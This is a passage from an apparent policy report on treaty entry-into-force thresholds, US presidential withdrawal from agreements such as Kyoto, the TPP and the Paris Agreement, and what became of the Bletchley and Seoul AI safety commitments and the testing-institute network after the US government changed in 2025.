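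The United States had produced 36 percent of those emissions, as the Sun Journal reported. With a threshold of 55 percent, a country needed more than 45 percent to block the protocol alone, so the American refusal could not stop it. It did use up most of the room for anyone else to refuse. If countries with a combined share *a* have already dropped out, another country with share *s* becomes pivotal when

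*s* > 1 − *T* − *a*

where *T* is the threshold. For Kyoto, 1 − 0.55 − 0.36 leaves 0.09. After the American exit, then, any country with more than 9 percent of the emissions could block the protocol, and Russia had 17.4 percent. Australia also refused, which left even less room. More than 120 countries had ratified by the time *Russia Agonizes Over Kyoto Protocol* appeared, but the protocol was still 11 percentage points short. Russia was the only country left that could close the gap.

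A treaty's threshold for entry into force can decide whether one country can block it. Under the TPP's 85 percent threshold, the United States could have blocked Kyoto on its own. Kyoto's 55 percent threshold would not have saved the TPP, however, because the United States held 60 percent of the signatories' GDP.

Russia made good use of its position. Its prime minister announced in 2002 that it would ratify, but President Vladimir Putin waited until late 2004. Henry and Sundstrom (2007) argue in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* that Putin delayed partly to see what other governments would offer. The protocol required little of Russia, whose emissions had fallen by about 30 percent between 1990 and 2000 as Soviet-era industry collapsed. Russia could also hope to sell its spare emission allowances abroad, though the American refusal had sharply cut their likely price. In 2001, estimates of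 Russia's potential annual income from these sales ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion; by 2004, one consultancy put it between $150 million and $2 billion.

The European Union supplied another incentive in May 2004, when it agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin said that Russia would speed up its preparations to ratify. He denied that there was a formal bargain, though a Russian envoy had publicly linked the two issues. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a statistical study of the ratifications, found that European countries ratified together and offered incentives, such as EU membership, to most of the other participants. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

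### The test-ban treaty's 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only if all 44 countries that took part in its final negotiations and had nuclear reactors ratify it. India, one of the 44, opposed the treaty in 1996 and refused to sign it. That alone would have kept the treaty out of force even if the United States, China and Russia had all ratified it.

The countries that want the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to take effect could, in principle, do what the eleven remaining TPP members did. They could sign a second treaty that incorporated the first without the requirement that 44 listed countries ratify it. But most of them have no nuclear weapons and no plans to test any, so they would mainly be promising to continue not testing. They could start on-site inspections, though only in the countries least likely to test. The negotiators required all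 44 to ratify because they wanted the ban to cover every country likely to test, which made the treaty more useful if it took effect but much less likely to do so.

### What the survivors had in common

Both agreements that survived had a threshold for entry into force that the remaining countries could either meet or rewrite. Kyoto's was just low enough to meet without the United States. The TPP's was not, but the remaining eleven countries could replace it because they didn't need American permission to sign a new treaty. Supporters of a test ban have the same legal freedom but lack a good reason to use it.

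The remaining members' reason to stay has to come from benefits that do not depend on the absent country. The eleven could still cut tariffs on trade with one another. Schott adds that several governments, especially Abe's, wanted to use the agreement to advance economic reforms at home, and that they valued its rules on newer kinds of commerce. They also wanted an alternative to a rival Asian trade agreement in which China would have great influence. Such benefits help explain why Vietnam stayed after losing most of its expected gains.

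The benefits that keep countries in an agreement can come from outside it. Russia expected much less money from Kyoto after the American exit but still ratified, because the European Union had something else to offer. Leadership mattered partly because the leaders had benefits to offer. Japan accounted for nearly half of the eleven remaining members' GDP and had already ratified the original TPP, so its commitment made the new agreement worth joining for others. The European Union could offer trade concessions and, to some countries, membership. A small country could call meetings, as Chile did, but it could not have replaced as much of what the United States had taken away.

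Three treaties are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and the conditions are not independent. Japan, for example, was willing to lead partly because it still had $46 billion a year to gain. The conditions are still a reasonable place to start when asking whether an agreement on frontier AI could lose a major country and continue.

### Is a smaller agreement worth having?

A treaty can survive in law and still achieve little, as the Kyoto Protocol did. According to the International Energy Agency's *CO2 Emissions from Fuel Combustion Highlights* (2010), the participating countries' targets added up to a cut of only about 4.7 percent. Since the United States had produced more than a third of the industrialised countries' emissions in 1990, this comes to roughly 3 percent for the whole group. China and other developing countries had no binding limits. Russia, whose support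 had saved the protocol, could meet its target while doing almost nothing, and Henry and Sundstrom describe this as its most likely course.

The protocol also failed to keep some members committed for long. Canada withdrew in 2012, and Japan, New Zealand and Russia took on no new targets in the second round, according to the encyclopedia article *Kyoto Protocol*. The protocol did produce better information about emissions, which was useful but fell far short of what the negotiators had set out to achieve. Russia, the last industrialised country to submit a complete inventory, did so in 2007.

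The objection is weaker against the CPTPP. Members of a trade agreement can keep most of its benefits for themselves, so they still gain if a large economy stays out, though less than if it joined. A smaller climate agreement may fail to achieve its purpose, because the benefits of lower emissions go to everyone, including countries that refuse to cut their own, and an outsider's rising emissions can cancel the members' cuts.

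Members of a trade agreement can also hope that exclusion will eventually bring the absent country back. Petri and colleagues thought the United States might change its mind once it saw what it was losing. But they estimated the direct loss at only $2 billion a year, less than 0.01 percent of American income. The United States also gave up the $131 billion a year it would have gained by joining, but voters seldom notice income they never had. Nearly eight years after the CPTPP took effect, the United States is still outside it.

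## Would ratification have protected the agreement?

Obama never got a vote in Congress on the TPP, but ratification would probably not have kept the United States in it. American presidents have withdrawn from many ratified agreements, and no court has stopped them. Ratification could still have helped the other eleven countries if the agreement had taken effect before the United States left.

### Who can take the United States out of a treaty

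The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to agree before a president can make a treaty, but it contains no rule about leaving one. Nineteenth-century presidents generally asked Congress or the Senate before leaving a treaty, as Curtis Bradley recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*. Presidents began to act alone early in the twentieth century, and this became the norm under Franklin Roosevelt.

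The practice reached the Supreme Court in 1979, after President Jimmy Carter ended a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* the Court dismissed the case without hearing argument. Six of the nine justices agreed that the courts should not decide it, but for different reasons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Goldwater v. Carter*. Four, led by William Rehnquist, considered it a political question. Lewis Powell rejected that view and thought the suit premature because Congress and the president had not yet reached an impasse.

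The Court therefore never ruled that a president may unilaterally withdraw from a treaty. It left Carter's decision standing, and later presidents have relied on the practice. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the mainstream view today is that a president may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's resolution nor an act of Congress has limited withdrawal.

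Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, is the best-known dissenter. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), he argued that the Constitution gives the president no general power to withdraw from agreements unilaterally. He proposed requiring the same kind of consent to leave as to join, so a president would need the approval of Congress or two thirds of the Senate to leave a treaty. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, find the theory compelling but note that no court has squarely adopted it.

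### Agreements that Congress approved

The TPP would have gone to both houses of Congress rather than to the Senate as a treaty, and scholars disagree about whether agreements approved this way are harder to leave. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, so a president who ends a trade agreement alone is acting in an area that Congress largely controls. In *Withdrawing from NAFTA*, Peck (2019) concluded that the president probably lacked the authority to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) without Congress, although the exit would be valid internationally.

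Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, took the opposite view. He argued that if presidents can leave treaties that two thirds of the Senate approved, there is no persuasive reason to treat agreements approved by simple majorities differently. He pointed out that these agreements are binding international instruments as well as the subject of statutes, and that Congress appears to have accepted in its trade laws that presidents may use the exit clauses.

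The government's own lawyers agreed with him. In *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (October 2018), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law, concluded that Trump could leave NAFTA on six months' notice without further legislation. The office had an obvious interest in presidential power, but a president considering an exit would follow its advice, and a court might never review it.

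A president cannot repeal the law that Congress passed to carry out an agreement. That may give the agreement less protection than it seems to, because Congress has written some trade laws to lapse when the agreement ends, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes.

### What a vote in 2016 would have changed

Even if Congress had approved the TPP in the lame-duck session of late 2016 and Obama had notified New Zealand at once, the agreement would not have been in force when Trump took office. All twelve countries would have had to finish their procedures by about 21 November 2016, sixty days before the inauguration, and Japan, the first to finish, did so only on inauguration day. Otherwise, the earliest possible date was 5 April 2018. Trump would have inherited a US-ratified agreement that did not yet bind any country, and he could probably have retracted the American notification. The other eleven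 countries could not then have met the threshold of 85 percent of the signatories' combined GDP, because the United States accounted for 60 percent of it.

Trump would have found it much harder to stop an agreement already in force. He could have given notice in January 2017 and withdrawn the United States in July, but under the Vienna Convention's default rule the treaty would have continued among the other eleven countries. They would have lost access to the American market and might have wanted to renegotiate some terms, as they did in the CPTPP. But they would not have needed a new treaty to start cutting tariffs on one another's goods.

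Ratification might also have made it politically harder for Trump to leave. He had threatened to quit NAFTA since his 2016 campaign, yet in May 2017 his administration told Congress that it intended to renegotiate instead. NAFTA had been in force since 1994, and many American companies had built their supply chains around it, while nobody had yet built anything around the TPP. The comparison suggests that years of operation protect an agreement better than ratification does. A TPP in force for only a few months would have had little of that protection.

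### The best-known American exits

Presidents of both parties have left agreements that took quite different legal forms.

| Agreement | Form in US law | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with Taiwan, 1954 | Treaty approved by the Senate | One year | Carter ended it; the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Treaty approved by the Senate | Six months | George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001; it ended in June 2002 |
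| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Treaty approved by the Senate | Six months | Trump announced the exit in October 2018; the treaty ended in August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Treaty approved by the Senate | Six months | The United States left in November 2020 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | None | Trump left in May 2018 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Executive agreement | One year, but not in the first three years | Out in November 2020, back in February 2021, out again in January 2026 |

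The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and Bush wanted to build such defences. Members of Congress led by Dennis Kucinich sued to stop him from leaving the treaty, but a federal district court dismissed the suit in 2002, calling treaty termination a political question that "cannot be resolved by the courts", as Nevitt and Patel recount. Countries also sometimes leave a treaty because another party has broken it, and the United States left the INF Treaty, which banned an entire class of land-based missiles, after accusing Russia of cheating.

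Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Because the United States regarded the deal as a political commitment, Trump could drop it and reimpose sanctions without a notice period. About a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. Koh argued that Congress should have had a say even here, since the president was using powers over foreign commerce that Congress had delegated.

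The first exit from the Paris Agreement was much slower. No party could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), the Trump administration announced its intention to leave in 2017 but could not file notice until November 2019, and the exit took effect a year later, the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was out for only about three and a half months. The three-year restriction had long expired when Trump returned in 2025, so the second exit took just one year. *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) reported that the United States is the only country to have left the agreement, and that it has done so twice.

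In these cases the legal form mainly affected how long an exit took. It may also have affected which agreements Trump left first. In his first term he left the Paris Agreement, which had never gone to the Senate, but he stayed in the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition. He left the convention in his second term. Controversy could also explain this order, because presidents tend to avoid the Senate when an agreement is too controversial to win two thirds of the votes, and the next president is most likely to leave controversial agreements anyway.

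### Sixty-six bodies in one memorandum

Trump ordered the exit from the climate convention as part of a far larger withdrawal. On 4 February 2025 he had told the Secretary of State to review every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to or funded, and every treaty it was party to. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum ordering agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies "as soon as possible". The memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it.

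Besides the climate convention, the list includes the UN Population Fund, the International Law Commission and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. It also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories. The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* that the bodies wasted taxpayers' money and undermined American independence.

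Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that most of the 66 bodies in the memorandum are not treaties, conventions or even organisations. Many are informal groups or offices inside the United Nations. The memorandum also instructed officials rather than giving formal notice to anyone abroad, so what happened next depended on the body.

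- **The climate convention.** The United States gave notice in February 2026 and remains a party until the following February. No other country has ever left. In practice the United States had already stopped taking part: in 2025 it sent no delegation to the annual summit and did not submit a required report on its emissions.
- **The IPCC.** It has no exit procedure, because any member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. The American government had already missed both of its 2025 plenary meetings, Carbon Brief found, though 55 authors from American institutions were still working on its next reports.
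- **Offices and programmes inside the United Nations.** The United States has no separate membership of most of these. For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation and funding "to the extent permitted by law". The government can stay away from meetings and stop voluntary payments, but it still owes its regular UN dues, which are about 22 percent of the organisation's main budget.
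- **Informal groups.** The Global Counterterrorism Forum, for example, has no treaty and so no withdrawal rule, as Jain (2026), in *Sixty-Six at Once*, explains. A government can leave such a group just by not turning up.
- **Independent organisations with their own rules.** The government can leave some of these at once and others only after a waiting period.

For most of the bodies on the list, the loss of American money may matter more than the date of any legal exit. Jain thinks losing that money could threaten the survival of the UN University and the UN's Peacebuilding Fund.

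The memorandum left Trump's review open, and further exits have followed. *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift away* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the United States notified the Council of Europe that it was leaving the Group of States against Corruption, which it had joined in 2000. Only Russia and Belarus had left the group before.

### Returning without a new Senate vote

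International law makes it easy for a future president to rejoin the climate convention. The United States would become a party again 90 days after depositing the necessary document, and could rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days later. Nevitt and Patel calculate that a president who took office in January 2029 could have the country back in both within 120 days.

The difficulty in rejoining a treaty is domestic, because the Senate has become much less likely to approve treaties. *Rejoining Treaties* (Galbraith, 2020) notes that from 2001 to 2010 the Senate approved only one treaty that any senator was recorded as voting against. If rejoining required a new two-thirds vote, many exits would be close to permanent.

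Galbraith argues that the Senate's original vote is enough for a president to rejoin a treaty. Senate resolutions approving treaties usually have no expiry date, and presidents already rely on old ones, sometimes ratifying a treaty years after the Senate approved it. George W. Bush also took the United States back into UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, apparently relying on the law under which it had first joined. Galbraith adds that if a withdrawal cancelled the Senate's consent, one president could erase a decision made by two thirds of the Senate. Galbraith accepts that the Senate's original resolution might rule out a return, or that Congress might pass a law against one.

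Others are less sure. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School told Carbon Brief that nobody had tested the theory in court. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thought the need for Senate approval left "no way back now". Most of the lawyers quoted on the question find Galbraith's argument stronger. Courts are reluctant to review exits, and that reluctance would probably protect a return as well.

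Even a sound domestic legal argument cannot restore every agreement the United States has left. The United States could not revive the INF Treaty without Russia's consent, and it would have to negotiate to join the CPTPP like any other applicant. It can easily return only to agreements that remain open to it on the old terms.

### How common are exits?

A list of famous withdrawals is weak evidence of how often withdrawals happen, because it leaves out every agreement that a new president kept. Presidents have ended "dozens" of treaties on their own since *Goldwater v. Carter*, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, and most of these exits caused little controversy. By comparison, the State Department reported 223 binding agreements to Congress in about eighteen months. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the larger one includes executive agreements, but they suggest that the United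 States leaves only a small share of the agreements it joins.

Other countries also seem to rarely leave major agreements. No other party has left the UN climate convention in more than thirty years, and none has left the Paris Agreement. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, Burundi and the Philippines have left the Rome Statute, and Mali is due to leave the Statute in 2027. Most members of both treaties stayed.

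The average may be the wrong comparison for an agreement on frontier AI, though. Most agreements concern technical matters that few voters care about, such as air services or tax. The risk is much higher for the few that divide the two main American parties. The presidency has changed parties three times since the United States joined the Paris Agreement, and each new president reversed his predecessor's policy on it. The American exit rate may also be rising. In 2020 Galbraith described presidential withdrawals from treaties as historically rare and usually well-founded, but the 2026 memorandum makes that description harder to apply now.

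### Congress's attempt to protect NATO

Congress has tried to protect one treaty in advance, the North Atlantic Treaty, which created the NATO military alliance. In December 2023, after Trump had repeatedly expressed doubts about NATO, Congress passed a law as part of its annual defence bill that forbids the president to leave the alliance without either the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. The law also bars the government from spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal. The treaty itself lets a member leave a year after giving notice.

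It is unclear whether the law would work. Congress had earlier required the government to give it 120 days' notice before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries make surveillance flights over one another's territory. The administration ignored the requirement in 2020, which allowed it to leave before the next inauguration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC*. The Office of Legal Counsel called the requirement an unconstitutional interference with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy". If Congress cannot make a president wait 120 days, it presumably cannot forbid an exit.

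Bradley disagrees with the Office of Legal Counsel. He thinks presidents gained the power to leave treaties through long practice, mostly while Congress stayed silent, and that they share this power with Congress, which can limit it by law. *Leaving the Twilight Zone* points out that the generation that wrote the Constitution regarded statutes as a proper way to end treaties, which gives some support to his view that Congress shares the power.

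The NATO law would also remove the reason Powell gave for dismissing Goldwater's suit, because a president who left NATO in defiance of it would have brought the two branches to an impasse. But somebody would still need standing to sue, and the courts would have to agree to decide the case, so a foreign government could hardly plan on a favourable ruling. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) observes that few scholars had considered what would happen if a president refused to comply.

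Even if the law succeeded, it would protect only US membership in NATO. A president could still withdraw troops or cast doubt on whether the United States would defend an ally. The United States did much the same with the climate convention in 2025, when it remained a party but stopped attending meetings, submitting reports and contributing money.

### Should a new government be free to leave?

Voters who elect a new government often want it to change policy, including foreign policy, so a reversal is not always a failure. If a departing Congress had approved the TPP in the weeks after the 2016 election, it would have committed the country to an agreement that both major candidates had campaigned against. A country also needs some way to withdraw from an agreement when a partner cheats or circumstances change.

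Galbraith argues that letting presidents leave and return at will allows them to "zig-zag their way through treaties", but also lets voters correct what an earlier government did. If presidents could leave on their own but not return on their own, the system would favour disengagement, whatever voters later wanted.

This argument is weaker when one person makes the decision. A president can leave a treaty without asking either house of Congress, even if two thirds of the Senate approved it. Under Koh's rule, a new government could still leave, but it would need a vote of Congress. That would make exits slower and probably rarer. It might also keep the United States in some agreements that most voters no longer wanted.

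Foreign governments have no vote in American elections but bear much of the harm when the US reverses a commitment. Vietnam had agreed to amend its labour laws in return for market access that it never got. Edie Hofmeister, a lawyer quoted in *Trump administration withdraws from dozens of international organisations in unprecedented move* (Farand, 2026), warned that repeatedly leaving and rejoining would further erode trust in American leadership. A partner that expects a promise to last only four years will offer less in return for it.

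The case for allowing withdrawal is unusually good for frontier AI agreements, because the technology changes so quickly that limits written for one generation of models may fit the next badly. But a country that slowed its own companies in return for an American promise could struggle to catch up if the next president dropped that promise.

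## What became of multilateral AI commitments when the US government changed?

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, no international agreement obliged the United States to restrain its AI companies. Under Joe Biden, the country had joined two declarations and a network of government institutes that test AI models, but all three were only political commitments. It had also signed one treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which was not yet in force.

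Trump never formally renounced the declarations or withdrew the US from the network, but he revoked the domestic policy behind them, and his administration changed the American institute's mission.

### What governments had promised

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed there on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The participants resolved to cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act" on such risks. Together they would build a scientific understanding of the risks, and each government would develop its own policies to deal with them, including safety-testing tools and more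 transparency from companies.

The declaration requires so little that it is very hard to break. It sets no limit on any model, and the nearest thing to a deadline was a hope of meeting again in 2024. The governments accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", so a government that repealed all its AI rules could claim to be acting consistently with the text. The declaration has no exit clause or depositary, and it ends with a list of "the countries represented" rather than signatories.

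Some of what the summit started has lasted. Governments met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The British government told Parliament that the summit had produced plans for a "State of the Science" report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report became the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026.

The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 had fewer backers: the European Union and ten countries, including the United States but not China. Companies made separate pledges at the same summit. *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, supports efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. An annex, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), sets out the leaders' "shared ambition" to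 link the institutes in a network. It suggests that members might share information about models, monitor incidents and design tests together, but does not commit anyone to do so.

The network was the most concrete result of the two summits. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won the election. The United States was its first chair. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. They agreed on a mission statement and six principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI, including that assessments should be transparent and reproducible.

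They had also finished a first joint test, led by experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The experts tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, for general academic knowledge, a tendency to make things up and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. This was useful groundwork, but finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon would take much more work.

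Some of the network's funding was as vulnerable to a change of government as its purpose was. Governments and charities announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The United States planned to provide $3.8 million of this through USAID, its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

### What Trump changed at home

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Among other things, it required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. This was probably the most important American policy of the kind governments promised at Bletchley. But any later president could revoke the order.

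Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 measures he revoked at once, most of them unrelated to AI, and he gave no reason specific to it. He reported the revocation to Congress in March, apparently because Biden's order had amended an older emergency order on cyberattacks.

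Three days after the revocation, Trump set out his own policy in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered this policy. Neither of Trump's orders mentions Bletchley, Seoul or the network.

The US AI Safety Institute survived the review but was renamed. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the renaming was deliberate, because it moved the priority from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

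The new mission only partly supports that reading. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Governments at Bletchley had also singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. But they had also worried about losing control of AI systems that do not act as intended, which is not on the centre's list of tasks.

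The centre's international role changed more than its domestic one. The year before, its predecessor had become chair of a network meant to bring foreign governments' approaches closer together. The centre would now represent American interests by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The centre has since become a weaker scientific partner. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff informally answered to a White House office. It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It may still share findings privately with other institutes, but unpublished work adds little to the common body of evidence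 that governments wanted at Bletchley.

### Did the network survive?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in early December 2025 and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* still listed all ten original members, including the United States.

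That is a good result by the standards of this history. The United States, the network's largest member, had changed its government, its AI policy and the purpose of its own institute, and it was still taking part almost a year later. The network was also not among the 66 bodies that Trump ordered agencies to leave in January 2026. The technical work may have changed little, because a test of whether a model can find software flaws is the same whether its designers call it "safety" or "measurement".

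But the network's stated purpose has narrowed. In 2024 the members wanted a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them. The British announcement of December 2025 is about measuring what advanced AI can do, and about how public trust helps people adopt it. It uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. Good measurements can show that a model is dangerous, but somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable and what to do about it. The network never had the power to make those decisions, and its members now seem less inclined even to discuss them.

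US influence may not be the only reason the network dropped "safety" from its name. Britain explained the change as a response to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and it had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Still, keeping "safety" in the network's name would have been awkward for the US, which had just removed the word from its own institute's name. The other members had good reason to make it easy for the US to stay, since many of the leading AI companies are American.

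If that was part of the motive, the members did roughly the opposite of the eleven remaining TPP countries, which set American demands aside once the United States had left. The institutes kept the United States in the network and gave up some of what it disliked. The network has become weaker as a result, which may be one reason it survived with all ten members.

### What Washington refused and what it accepted

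Since January 2025, the United States has responded to several new proposals for international cooperation on AI and written some of its own. None of these proposals is a binding treaty.

| Date | Proposal | American response | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; Britain also refused |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration on supply chains | Led it | Six other countries at the launch |
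| February 2026 | UN scientific panel on AI | Voted against | 117 countries voted in favour |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Accepted | More than 80 countries and organisations, including China |
| June 2026 | Declaration on AI opportunity | Led it | 35 signatories in total |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration on supply chains | Led it | Nine other countries |

The Paris summit took place three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Its statement called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable, and said less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley text. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and the United States did not sign. Britain did not sign either, because it thought the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's own government had changed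 seven months earlier, and its decision shows that refusing to sign was not peculiar to Trump.

A year later the United States opposed a UN body much more openly. In 2025 the General Assembly had created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects and to report every year. When the Assembly came to appoint the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

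The United States objected to both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments that the UN set up alongside it. The US representative called the two a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States also said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence (Newsday, 2026). The administration complained that the selection of the panel's members had not been transparent.

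The worry about influence has some basis. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian expert on the panel, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. The claim about ceding authority is weaker. The panel can only summarise research, its members serve in a personal capacity, and two of them are American. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the UN had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

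Just over a week after that vote, the United States accepted the declaration of the New Delhi summit. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns access to AI and its economic benefits, and companies made separate pledges alongside it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible if "governance" means an institution that might one day judge American companies. The declaration creates no such institution, so the United States gave up very little by accepting it.

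The US government has meanwhile been building its own coalition, Pax Silica, which concerns the supply chains behind AI, such as chips, minerals and energy. Its declaration had seven signatories at launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the European Union had joined in June 2026. On the same day, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this second declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

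The newest agreement is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The State Department lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Early reports gave only nine. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) relayed a Financial Times list that omits Singapore. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later.

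The ten governments agreed on a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure, such as manufacturing know-how, ports and energy networks, that need protection from theft or control by hostile governments. They also proposed five working groups to coordinate policy. They described the task as "a shared endeavour" in which each participant's security depends on "the vigilance of all", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The State Department reasoned that no country could secure these supply chains alone.

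That is close to the argument the United States rejected at the UN, where Spain's representative said that AI required governance "that no State can build by itself". The United States has favoured agreements that protect AI technology from rivals or discourage regulation, especially when it leads them. It has refused those that might give other governments or the UN a say over how American companies develop AI. Neither the proposals' legal form nor a general dislike of cooperation therefore explains its choices. The New Delhi agreement fits this pattern less well, since the United States did not lead that summit, but the text committed it to almost nothing.

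A future president could also abandon the Pax Silica declarations as easily as Trump, whose administration sponsors the project, abandoned Biden's policy in 2025. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it planned to put $250 million into a fund for the project. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The coalition might still last longer than Bletchley's agenda, because its members hope to gain investment and reliable supplies from one another, much as the TPP countries hoped to gain trade.

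### Why nobody had to withdraw

The commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul were not legally binding and had no depositary, so Trump sent no withdrawal letter like the one that ended American involvement in the TPP. The UK government updated its page on the Bletchley Declaration in February 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order, and the page still lists the United States.

It is debatable whether the United States has broken its commitments. It revoked its main policy on AI risk, but the Bletchley Declaration let each government choose its own policies. It still tests models for some of the dangers that the declaration names, and it still belongs to the network. The other governments lost a partner that shared their aims, but the declaration could not have guaranteed that they would keep one.

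No government had a veto over the work that followed. Other countries could host the next summit, Britain could coordinate the network, and the General Assembly could appoint its panel by majority vote. Under a rule like the TPP's, the American vote against the panel in February 2026 would have blocked it. But it is easier to write reports without the United States than to test the newest American models, which requires access to them. The joint test of 2024 avoided that problem by using a model that was free to download.

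The lack of a formal exit also creates a problem for the countries that remain. The governments that met at Bletchley never received a clear refusal like the one that pushed the other TPP signatories into making a new agreement. They have had to work out how much of the American commitment is left from executive orders, a change of name and a few votes. They have made no new agreement on frontier AI safety to replace it.

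## Could a US exit block the first AI treaty?

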